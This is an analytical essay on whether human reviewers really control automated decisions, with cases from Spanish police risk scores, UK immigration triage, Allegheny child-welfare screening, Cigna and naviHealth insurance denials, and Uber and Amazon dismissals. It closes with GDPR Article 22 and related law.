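Even when a risk rating is informative, most of the women killed can be among those rated lowest. An officer's own judgement could help these women most, but so few women with low ratings are killed that even a careful officer would struggle to identify the ones in danger.

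The ministry has revised the system several times. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public interest, describes a new protocol from March 2019 that uses factors linked to homicide to flag cases "of special relevance". The number of high ratings almost doubled afterwards. In 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the "negligible" risk level and made "low" the minimum for an active case. Such changes may protect more women than individual overrides because they apply at every police station. But, as with the cut-off for a credit score, they leave control with the system's designers rather than the officer who meets the woman.

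### Immigration caseworkers in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration cases staff should deal with next. IPIC uses existing records, whereas VioGén uses a questionnaire that an official fills in. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, those records include data on people's detention, their health and vulnerabilities, and the electronic monitoring of those who must wear GPS tags while on immigration bail.

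The Home Office explained how the tool works to the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection and freedom of information in the UK. According to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), written rules include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions and recommend an action. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities. Staff receive the results in order of priority and accept or reject each recommendation.

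Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year requesting documents about IPIC before it received some of the training material. The group found that officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. They could also change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. The effect of this longer window is uncertain, because it gives an official, or perhaps a manager, more time to reverse a rejection but may also make a cautious official more willing to reject a recommendation. The required explanation more clearly burdens officials who disagree.

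A simple calculation shows why even a small difference in effort can matter. Suppose that a caseworker needs r minutes to check a file and w minutes to explain a rejection, while accepting takes no time at all. She expects to find a good reason for rejection in a share q of the files, and she would give up L minutes of her time to prevent a wrong action. Checking is worth her while only if

q·(L − w) > r.

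Suppose that q is 10%, L is 60 minutes and r is five minutes. If an explanation takes five minutes, the left side is 5.5 and she checks the files. If it takes 15 minutes, the left side is 4.5 and she accepts the recommendations without reading the files. The longer explanation stops her from looking for errors, not just from reporting the ones she finds. No caseworker does this calculation, and many would read the files out of a sense of duty, but a backlog creates the same pressure.

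Asking officials to explain why they overruled a score can show the people who maintain the rules where the rules are wrong. It also makes it harder for an official to drop a case as a favour or because it looks like hard work. An employer could keep these benefits and make accepting and overruling a score closer to equal effort by asking for a short reason either way. However, staff might soon paste the same sentence into every acceptance.

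The Home Office told the Commissioner that IPIC does not make decisions. It said it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation also does not trigger an action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. This complicates the comparison of effort, since accepting creates work too. If entering the action takes longer than explaining a rejection, a caseworker who wanted to save time would reject. But perhaps only entering an action counts as progress on the backlog.

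The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which case to prioritise, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. Both descriptions could be accurate if the tool recommends that an official consider deporting someone and leaves the decision to the official. Even then, the tool would have some control because it would choose whom officials consider, as software did when it drew up a recruiter's shortlist.

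The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's account in November 2024. His acceptance is some evidence for it, because he had read the passages the department withheld from the public. But the case was about whether the department could keep those passages secret, and user guides describe only how staff are supposed to work. The share of recommendations that staff reject would be more informative, but the department's replies in that case do not give it.

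In August 2025 the campaigners complained to the Commissioner about IPIC and a second tool used in electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. Privacy International's summary of the complaint gives no outcome.

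The Home Office has not announced that it is abandoning IPIC, and *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists it among the systems the department is trialling or using. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a Guardian article about Chiusi's report, includes the department's response that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum claims. That response defends the department's use of AI in general and does not address how caseworkers treat IPIC's recommendations.

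### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone phones the county to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. The tool uses county records, such as earlier child welfare cases and time in jail, to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home later. The allegation itself does not affect the score. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

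De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a software fault to test whether screeners simply followed the score. The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so some families' scores were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Screeners can do this if they also use other evidence of risk. For example, suppose the screen shows a score of 10 for two groups of families whose correct scores are 16 and 4. Screeners who go by the score alone will recommend investigating both groups equally often, but those who also use other evidence will recommend it more often for the first group. The screeners' decisions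 had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not just ignoring it.

Screeners could have produced this pattern without recognising that any particular score was faulty, by forming their own view of the family and giving the score only moderate weight. Even that would show that they have some real authority. The result may not extend to every kind of error, because these screeners could look at records that revealed what the tool had miscalculated. If a clerk had attached another family's history to the file, the mistake might have affected both the score and the screener's judgment. Although screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may still have followed many of them.

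*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares four years of screeners' decisions in the county with what would have happened if the score alone had decided. The score alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, and the screeners reduced it to 9%. In interviews for the study, screeners said they assessed the family's situation as a whole and made allowances for the tool's limitations. For instance, a family that has relied on public services for years has a long record, which can raise its score even if the new allegation is minor.

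County officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical, since the tool never decides alone. That is true, but the comparison is needed to find out what the screeners add. A more serious problem is that a smaller disparity does not prove that the decisions were better. The study's findings on accuracy were more mixed and depended on how the researchers measured it. The outcome that the tool predicts, removal from home, is itself an imperfect standard because it is a decision by public authorities, not a direct measure of harm to a child.

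### Why the screeners had more control

The screeners' own information helped them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Polish counsellors and Spanish police officers also spoke to the people concerned and could learn things that were not in the software's data. The difference is that in Poland and Spain the official entered much of what she heard as answers on a form, and the software calculated its result from them. To disagree, she had to claim that the software had produced the wrong result from answers she had entered herself. In Allegheny the score came from old records, so the screener still had to judge the new allegation and knew that the score did not include it.

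Supervisors who listened may also have made it easier for the screeners to disagree with the score, because they could share responsibility for an unusual decision. Getting their approval takes time, though, and the requirement could easily have discouraged disagreement instead. Polish counsellors, by contrast, reportedly feared how their superiors would react, which would have made even a simple change of profile risky. The IPIC caseworker's position is harder to judge without knowing how managers respond to a rejection. These explanations are plausible but unproven, because no study has compared the four systems directly and they differ in many other ways.

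The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Allegheny's screeners disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, far more often than the counsellors or the police officers. The rates are not strictly comparable, because what counts as disagreeing with a score out of 20 depends on the cut-off chosen. A higher rate also doesn't always mean better judgement, as the recruiters who often overruled a hiring test showed. The stronger evidence from Allegheny is that screeners treated right and wrong scores differently.

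An override rate mixes the two together. If m is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that officials change, and f the share of right ones that they change, then the override rate is

m·d + (1 − m)·f.

The Spanish figure of 95% acceptance is consistent with officials having full control, with their review being worthless, and with many cases in between. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and officials correct every mistake without changing anything else, they have full control and override 5% of its recommendations. If the system is wrong in 40% of cases and officials change one recommendation in twenty at random, their review is worthless, but the override rate is still 5%.

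A very low override rate limits how many errors officials can be correcting. If a tenth of the Polish profiles were wrong, changing 0.58% of them could have corrected at most 5.8% of the errors. A defender of the counsellors' review would have to argue that the profiles were almost always right, or that counsellors had prevented most errors by choosing their answers carefully. The first is hard to reconcile with the fact that 80% of job centres wanted the system changed. If the second is true, the counsellors had some control, but only by working around the software.

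## Doctors and care coordinators at US health insurers

In many American states, a health insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors has reviewed it. The insurer therefore needs a doctor's signature even if software has already selected the claims to refuse. Journalists have described two companies that kept people in the process but removed much of their judgement from it. They reported that doctors at Cigna signed refusals too quickly to read the files, and that staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, knew their patients but risked their jobs if they departed from a computer's prediction.

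When insurers refuse to pay for care, they usually say it was not medically necessary. Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, explains that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has never paid for care that is not "reasonable and necessary", and that no binding rule defines those words. Private insurers use similar standards. Patients differ and medicine changes, so a precise definition would soon exclude treatment that some people need. But a loose standard gives a lot of power to whoever applies it, and the reviewing doctor is supposed to use judgement where the wording gives no answer.

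### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna could spend a few hundred dollars processing a medical denial, because a nurse screened the claim and then a doctor, called a medical director, reviewed it. Paying for a cheap test cost less than denying it. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in around 2010 to help find savings, built a system with his team to make denials cheaper. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the system in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff.

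Muney's team drew up a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. Software checked claims against the list. If a patient's diagnosis did not match the test or procedure, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

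Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for over 30 doctors.

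The savings depended on this speed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year for the test and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, and Cigna added it. Having someone read each file, as in an ordinary review, could have cost more than that.

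Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. When reporters asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that was incorrect but declined to give details. Both descriptions could be accurate if the system approves claims whose codes match its list and refuses the rest. But Cigna had been paying every claim for the nerve test without review, so using the list for that test could only add refusals, which does not fit Cigna's account well.

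Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain in 2021, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had cited his records, so reading a patient's records does not guarantee a sensible decision.

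As the former doctors describe it, PxDx is almost a pure case of what Wagner calls quasi-automation. Automation bias cannot explain the doctors' behaviour, because they never saw any evidence that contradicted the software. PxDx relied on a list of approved pairs, which does not learn or predict anything, so an employer can take the decisions out of a job without using artificial intelligence.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a class action in federal court in California, members of Cigna's employer plans claim that the company owed them a thorough, individual review by a physician. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

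### Staying within 1% at naviHealth

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare that private insurers run with public money. Several of these insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Humana, use NaviHealth to manage the care patients need after they leave the hospital. UnitedHealth's Optum division bought NaviHealth in May 2020. In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) investigated how NaviHealth used nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

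A case manager, or care coordinator, enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to use the toilet. The software looks for similar people among some six million earlier patients and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The case manager follows the patient's progress and decides whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop. A medical reviewer, one of naviHealth's doctors, makes the final decision.

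Several former employees found the predictions helpful but objected to how managers used them after the takeover. For 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days, and for 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the software predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay 101.

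One complicated case could use up that margin for a long time. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose stay nH Predict had estimated at 13.2 days, although the prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16. A case manager who obtained those 16 days would need cases totaling about 1,600 predicted days to keep the overrun to 1%, or 94 patients with 17-day predictions who all left on time. Under the 3% target, about 31 such patients would have been enough. Patients who left early could offset the overrun, and the 2023 target included stays cut short because the patient had returned to hospital.

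Chance alone could also make a case manager miss the target. Suppose the predictions are right on average, at 17 days, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. Over 400 patients, the average difference has a standard deviation of

8 / √400 = 0.4 days,

while 1% of 17 days is only 0.17. Even if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, the total would exceed the target about a third of the time. A case manager who wanted to be safe would have to end some stays earlier than she thought right.

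In 2023, NaviHealth fired Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked there as a case manager. She said she was fired for missing performance goals, including this one, and for falling behind on paperwork. Other former staff said managers asked them to explain appeals and late discharges, and questioned whether employees who repeatedly sought more days needed retraining. One training document suggested asking a nursing home that thought a patient was unsafe to leave, "Why would this patient be any different?" An obvious answer is that the prediction reflects an average, and some patients are sicker than average.

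UnitedHealth denies that it used nH Predict to refuse care or gave staff incentives to refuse care. It says that medical directors make those decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool is a guide to help patients, families and nursing homes plan. NaviHealth said that the 1% target was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge an employee on it alone. The internal documents confirm that the target appeared in a case manager's performance goals. It is less certain how often managers punished people for missing it, because that evidence comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

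The takeover may not explain everything either. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited the prediction when asserting that she had recovered enough. Her insurer, which was not part of UnitedHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

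Lynch used to tell angry relatives that she was only a messenger. She had no formal authority to refuse payment, but her recommendation could matter if the medical reviewer read it. In 2021, staff complained that one reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." NaviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document in a case. If the supervisor was right, the reviewer's role was partly nominal. A count of overrides would have suggested the opposite, because the reviewer often overruled staff, but those decisions left the software's discharge date in place.

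### Time and penalties

Cigna's doctors had no time to check a file and form a judgement. Case managers at naviHealth could form one but risked a penalty for acting on it. The time needed to check a file and the penalty for objecting are both part of the immigration caseworker's calculation.

Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared, and one who spent five minutes on each file would have taken 250 times as long as average. At naviHealth, case managers had often already met the patient, so they could see with little extra effort when the prediction was wrong. But a case manager who objected could lose a good performance review or even her job. If she cared more about that than about preventing a wrong denial, she had no reason to object, however strong her evidence was.

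More time per case might have let a Cigna doctor notice why van Terheyden needed his test. It would not have removed naviHealth's target, although naviHealth's staff were short of time too. One case manager there had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in a recent week, and said that nobody could handle all the information properly. Protection from discipline would have helped Lynch, but not a Cigna doctor who had no file in front of her.

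Neither practice proves that the decisions were worse overall. For decades, some nursing homes kept patients longer than necessary because they earned more that way. Most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is also lower. In a 2022 paper, Optum executives reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care. Muney argues that PxDx identified only claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Independent doctors could test this by re-examining a random sample of refusals. When Ross and Herman investigated, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performed in practice, so appeals are the main outside evidence.

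### Why appeals miss most errors

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examines how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 1,000 requests, the insurers refused 120 and reversed about 21 of those refusals on appeal, while about 98 were never appealed.

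Suppose that every reversed refusal was wrong and every refusal upheld on appeal was right. Let a be the share of refusals that patients appeal, v the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed refusals that were also wrong. The overall share of wrong refusals is then

a·v + (1 − a)·u.

By the inspector general's figures, about 17% of all refusals were appealed and overturned. The overall share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 99%, if all of those were wrong.

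It is probably well below 99%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some people with strong cases are too ill or too poor to appeal, or don't know that they can. Van Terheyden had the advantage of being a doctor. Chris Comfort, chief operating officer of a palliative-care hospital in the Bronx, told Ross and Herman that appeals could take up to two and a half years for patients who had three months to live. A reversal doesn't always prove that the refusal was careless, because the appeal may include records the original reviewer never received.

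NaviHealth processed half of all the requests in the inspector general's review. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These figures cover admission to a nursing facility rather than the length of a stay, so they are not evidence about the accuracy of nH Predict's discharge dates. The reversal rate was high across the whole group, which suggests that poor initial reviews were not unique to naviHealth.

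The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of refusals based on nH Predict and won about 90% of those appeals. The "90% error rate" that social media posts quote for the software comes from this allegation. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the figure covers only refusals that someone challenged. If the allegation is right, patients appealed about two of every 1,000 refusals, and the results of those appeals are very weak evidence about the other 998. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers made a similar but more cautious inference about Cigna in 2023. She wrote in a letter, reported by ProPublica, that if an 80% reversal rate for other Cigna denials was at all typical, PxDx was leaving policyholders to pay for care that their insurance should have covered.

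A low appeal rate also makes errors cheap for the insurer. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If it wrongly denies a $300 test, it can expect to pay at most $15 later, on average, plus the cost of handling the appeal, so it has little financial reason to let doctors work more slowly. Doctors would also learn little about their mistakes. At that rate, a medical director who signed 60,000 denials in a month would face about 3,000 appeals and get no sign that any of the other 57,000 were wrong.

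### The case against UnitedHealth

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites the report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. The timing suggests that the software's predictions may have contributed, but UnitedHealthcare also took on naviHealth's staff and procedures, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the predictions.

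The court issued that order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action that began in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, was ten days into her stay when her insurer told her it would stop paying. She could not walk without help or say more than a few words. According to Ziegler's summary of the complaint, she went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed.

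In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrode the state laws behind them. He let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith, because it had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court may therefore have to decide whether a physician who signs a refusal because of a predicted date has really made the decision.

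UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named patients. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on care after hospital. The company may withhold the source code and data. The personnel records may be more useful than these for judging who had control, because employees who would lose their jobs for departing from a prediction have to treat it as a rule, even if it is accurate and its makers meant well.

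No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The plaintiffs had argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth was more than a year too late to add a filed-rate defence, which can block lawsuits that would in effect change a regulator-approved price.

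### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting artificial intelligence, algorithms or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional with the right expertise may make those decisions, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software also may not rely solely on group data.

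SB 1120's wording would cover PxDx, even though PxDx is only a matching list, because the law is not limited to AI. A doctor who never opened the file could not have considered the patient's history. California regulations already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble meeting that state's requirements. A former Cigna official said the company's lawyers had nevertheless approved the idea for PxDx. SB 1120 is more explicit than the earlier rules, but it sets no minimum review time, and a denial letter does not show how long the doctor spent on the case.

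Arizona's HB 2175, which passed in 2025 and took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Individual review would rule out signing 50 denials at once.

These laws would have had much less effect on naviHealth's practice. Its medical reviewers were physicians who, according to the company, decided each case using Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth could also argue that nH Predict did not rely solely on group data, since it used each patient's diagnosis and ability to function. In Arizona, a doctor who cited both the predicted date and an improvement in the patient's walking would not have relied solely on the software. A reviewer who ignored the case notes would probably have broken both laws. But neither protects a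 case manager who asks for more days or bans performance targets, so naviHealth could have kept its 1% target.

Other states worded their 2025 laws differently. Nebraska's LB 77 forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial, leaving the same gap as Arizona's law. Texas's SB 815 is stricter and bars an automated system from making an adverse decision even in part. A court could apply that ban to a prediction that sets the date for ending payment, though an insurer would no doubt argue that the software only supplied information.

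These laws would mostly not have applied to naviHealth, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna to administer the plan.

Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage have required insurers to consider each person's circumstances instead of relying on software that ignores them. A court held in 1987, in *Fox v. Bowen*, that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, according to Ross and Herman. NaviHealth says its physicians make such assessments. The Senate report, which Ziegler quotes, criticized the Medicare agency for not giving specific enough guidance on keeping predictive technology separate from decisions about patients.

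Ziegler argues that regulators focus too much on the procedure before a denial, and wants patients to have better access to appeals and insurers to disclose more about their denials. The inspector general recommended that the Medicare agency address whatever is going wrong in the initial reviews and find out why denial rates vary so much between insurers and contractors. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations.

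## Human review of automated dismissals, and what the law requires

Employers also use software to pick out workers for dismissal, and a manager or review team usually confirms the result. In Europe, data protection law gives people extra rights when no human took a real part in a decision about them. In 2023 a court in Amsterdam therefore had to decide how much Uber's reviewers had contributed to the dismissal of four drivers.

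### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The drivers had worked in London, Birmingham and Lisbon until Uber closed their accounts for "fraudulent activity", which they denied. According to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, their union alleged that Uber had neither shown them the evidence nor let them appeal.

The accusations began with fraud-detection software, which applied dozens of rules to find different kinds of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), which covers a separate judgment, gives two examples of what Uber's systems detected: irregular trips, and software that drivers had installed to manipulate the Uber app. An irregular trip is ambiguous evidence because a driver may take a detour to raise the fare or to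 avoid a closed road, and he may be the only person who knows which.

Uber told the court that members of its risk team in Kraków investigated by hand every case the software flagged, and that two of them made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's report. If they worked as Uber described, they had the authority to clear a driver and some information that didn't come from the software.

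The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then closed or restored the account because of what the driver said. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of human review. The appeal judges overturned that finding.

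The appeal court found that Uber had unlawfully dismissed three of the four drivers by a solely automated decision. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, and the court considered that enough to make human intervention plausible.

The ruling was about what Uber could prove. Someone in Kraków may have read the three drivers' files carefully, but Uber could not show that this had affected the outcome. Its protocols only described how staff were supposed to work, and the Home Office's user guides have the same weakness as evidence about immigration caseworkers. An interview with the driver is better evidence, but it is not conclusive, because the interviewer may have no power to restore the account.

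A second reviewer may add little if both reviewers read the same report and never speak to the driver, because they will tend to miss the same mistakes by the software. If each reviewer missed half of the mistakes independently, together they would miss only a quarter.

The drivers also wanted to know how the software had assessed them. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings and a related one against the ride-hailing firm Ola, explains that the court limited the right to such an explanation to solely automated decisions. For those decisions, companies must disclose which factors the software used and, in general terms, how much weight each one had. Uber owed this explanation to the three drivers, but the court rejected the request of the driver Uber had interviewed, so giving a worker a hearing can reduce the explanation a company owes him.

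Metikoš objects to this result because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a person makes the final choice. Austria's data protection authority took the broader view in 2020 and ordered disclosure even though the decision was not fully automated.

Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. That worry is reasonable for the exact rules, but the court held that it could not justify withholding everything. Personnel Today reported that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

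In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a different case. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the investigation, says the Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports that 171 French drivers had complained, that Uber would appeal, and that the Dutch authority had not yet published its full decision.

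According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. Even if that is right, a reviewer who steps in after a suspension cannot prevent all of the harm, because a driver whom the team clears on the fourth day has already lost three days' income.

Uber makes some decisions that a person could hardly review one by one. In a Dutch collective action, a foundation claims that Uber also breaks the law by automatically setting drivers' pay for each trip and choosing who gets which ride, according to a document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website. If an employee had to approve every ride, customers would give up waiting. A person could have real authority over such decisions only by controlling the rules that produce them.

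### Supervisors at an Amazon warehouse

Uber said that people had made its decisions but could not prove it. Amazon gave two accounts of its system within about a year. In 2018 its lawyer wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board about a worker the company had fired from its Baltimore warehouse. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes the letter, which The Verge published in 2019. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors."

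When The Verge reported this, a spokesperson called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees, and Amazon said that supervisors could override the process. The two accounts are compatible if the system issued the termination and it took effect unless a supervisor stopped it. Each account also suited its audience. The labour board deals with employers who punish workers for organising, so it helps a company there if no supervisor singled the worker out, while pointing to supervisors helps a company respond to a news story about machines firing people.

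Amazon said it had terminated roughly 300 full-time workers at the warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, when about 2,500 people worked there full-time. Judging how much control supervisors had also requires knowing how many terminations they stopped. Another 300 cancellations would have meant they had considerable authority. If they had cancelled only three, their right to override would probably have been a formality, unless nearly all the terminations were justified.

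One of the system's measures was "time off task", the minutes a worker's scanner was idle. In 2021 Amazon began averaging this over a longer period. A worker whose scanner broke for an hour would have 60 idle minutes that day, but an average of only three a day over 20 shifts. Such a change can prevent many mistaken warnings without any supervisor having to notice them. Like the revisions to Spain's VioGén system, it leaves control with the people who design the measure.

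A supervisor may be reluctant to override a system even if no rule discourages it. The interviews in *From Tool to Agent* included five people in management, retail and supply-chain jobs whose work depended on software for scheduling, hiring or allocating resources. The software either directed the work or made recommendations that became the default, sometimes because of workplace norms or colleagues' expectations. A supervisor in that position who overrides the software has to justify herself to people who followed its recommendation.

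*From Tool to Agent* calls the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all authority over those outcomes has moved to an AI system. The study had only 16 participants and did not count overrides, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it suggests that a written right to override is weak evidence of control, and Amazon publicly offered little other evidence.

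### How European law decides whether a person took part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law that the Amsterdam court applied, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally let them contest the result and have a human intervene.

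Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may avoid it by adding a person to the process. This is why Wagner worried about quasi-automation. European regulators try to prevent this in their guidelines. As Metikoš summarises them, the human intervention must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. BDK Advokati adds that the review must draw on all the relevant data.

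This still draws a sharp line, although human review is a matter of degree. If a reviewer studies one file in 20 and approves the rest unread, a worker's rights may depend on whether his file was one of those studied. He is unlikely to know, so an employer's records of individual reviews matter more than its general policy.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. If that was right, she could not get an explanation from either of them, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

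The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore count as an automated decision even if someone at the bank later signs off on the outcome. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

By the same reasoning, a firm that sells employee performance scores could be making decisions about those employees if their employers rely heavily on the scores. The ruling does not specify how heavy that reliance must be.

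Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise specify what counts as meaningful, but ministers can make regulations about it.

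Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to override it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the Commissioner may treat their decisions as solely automated. An employer may therefore need to explain a low override rate, though the rate alone does not prove a breach.

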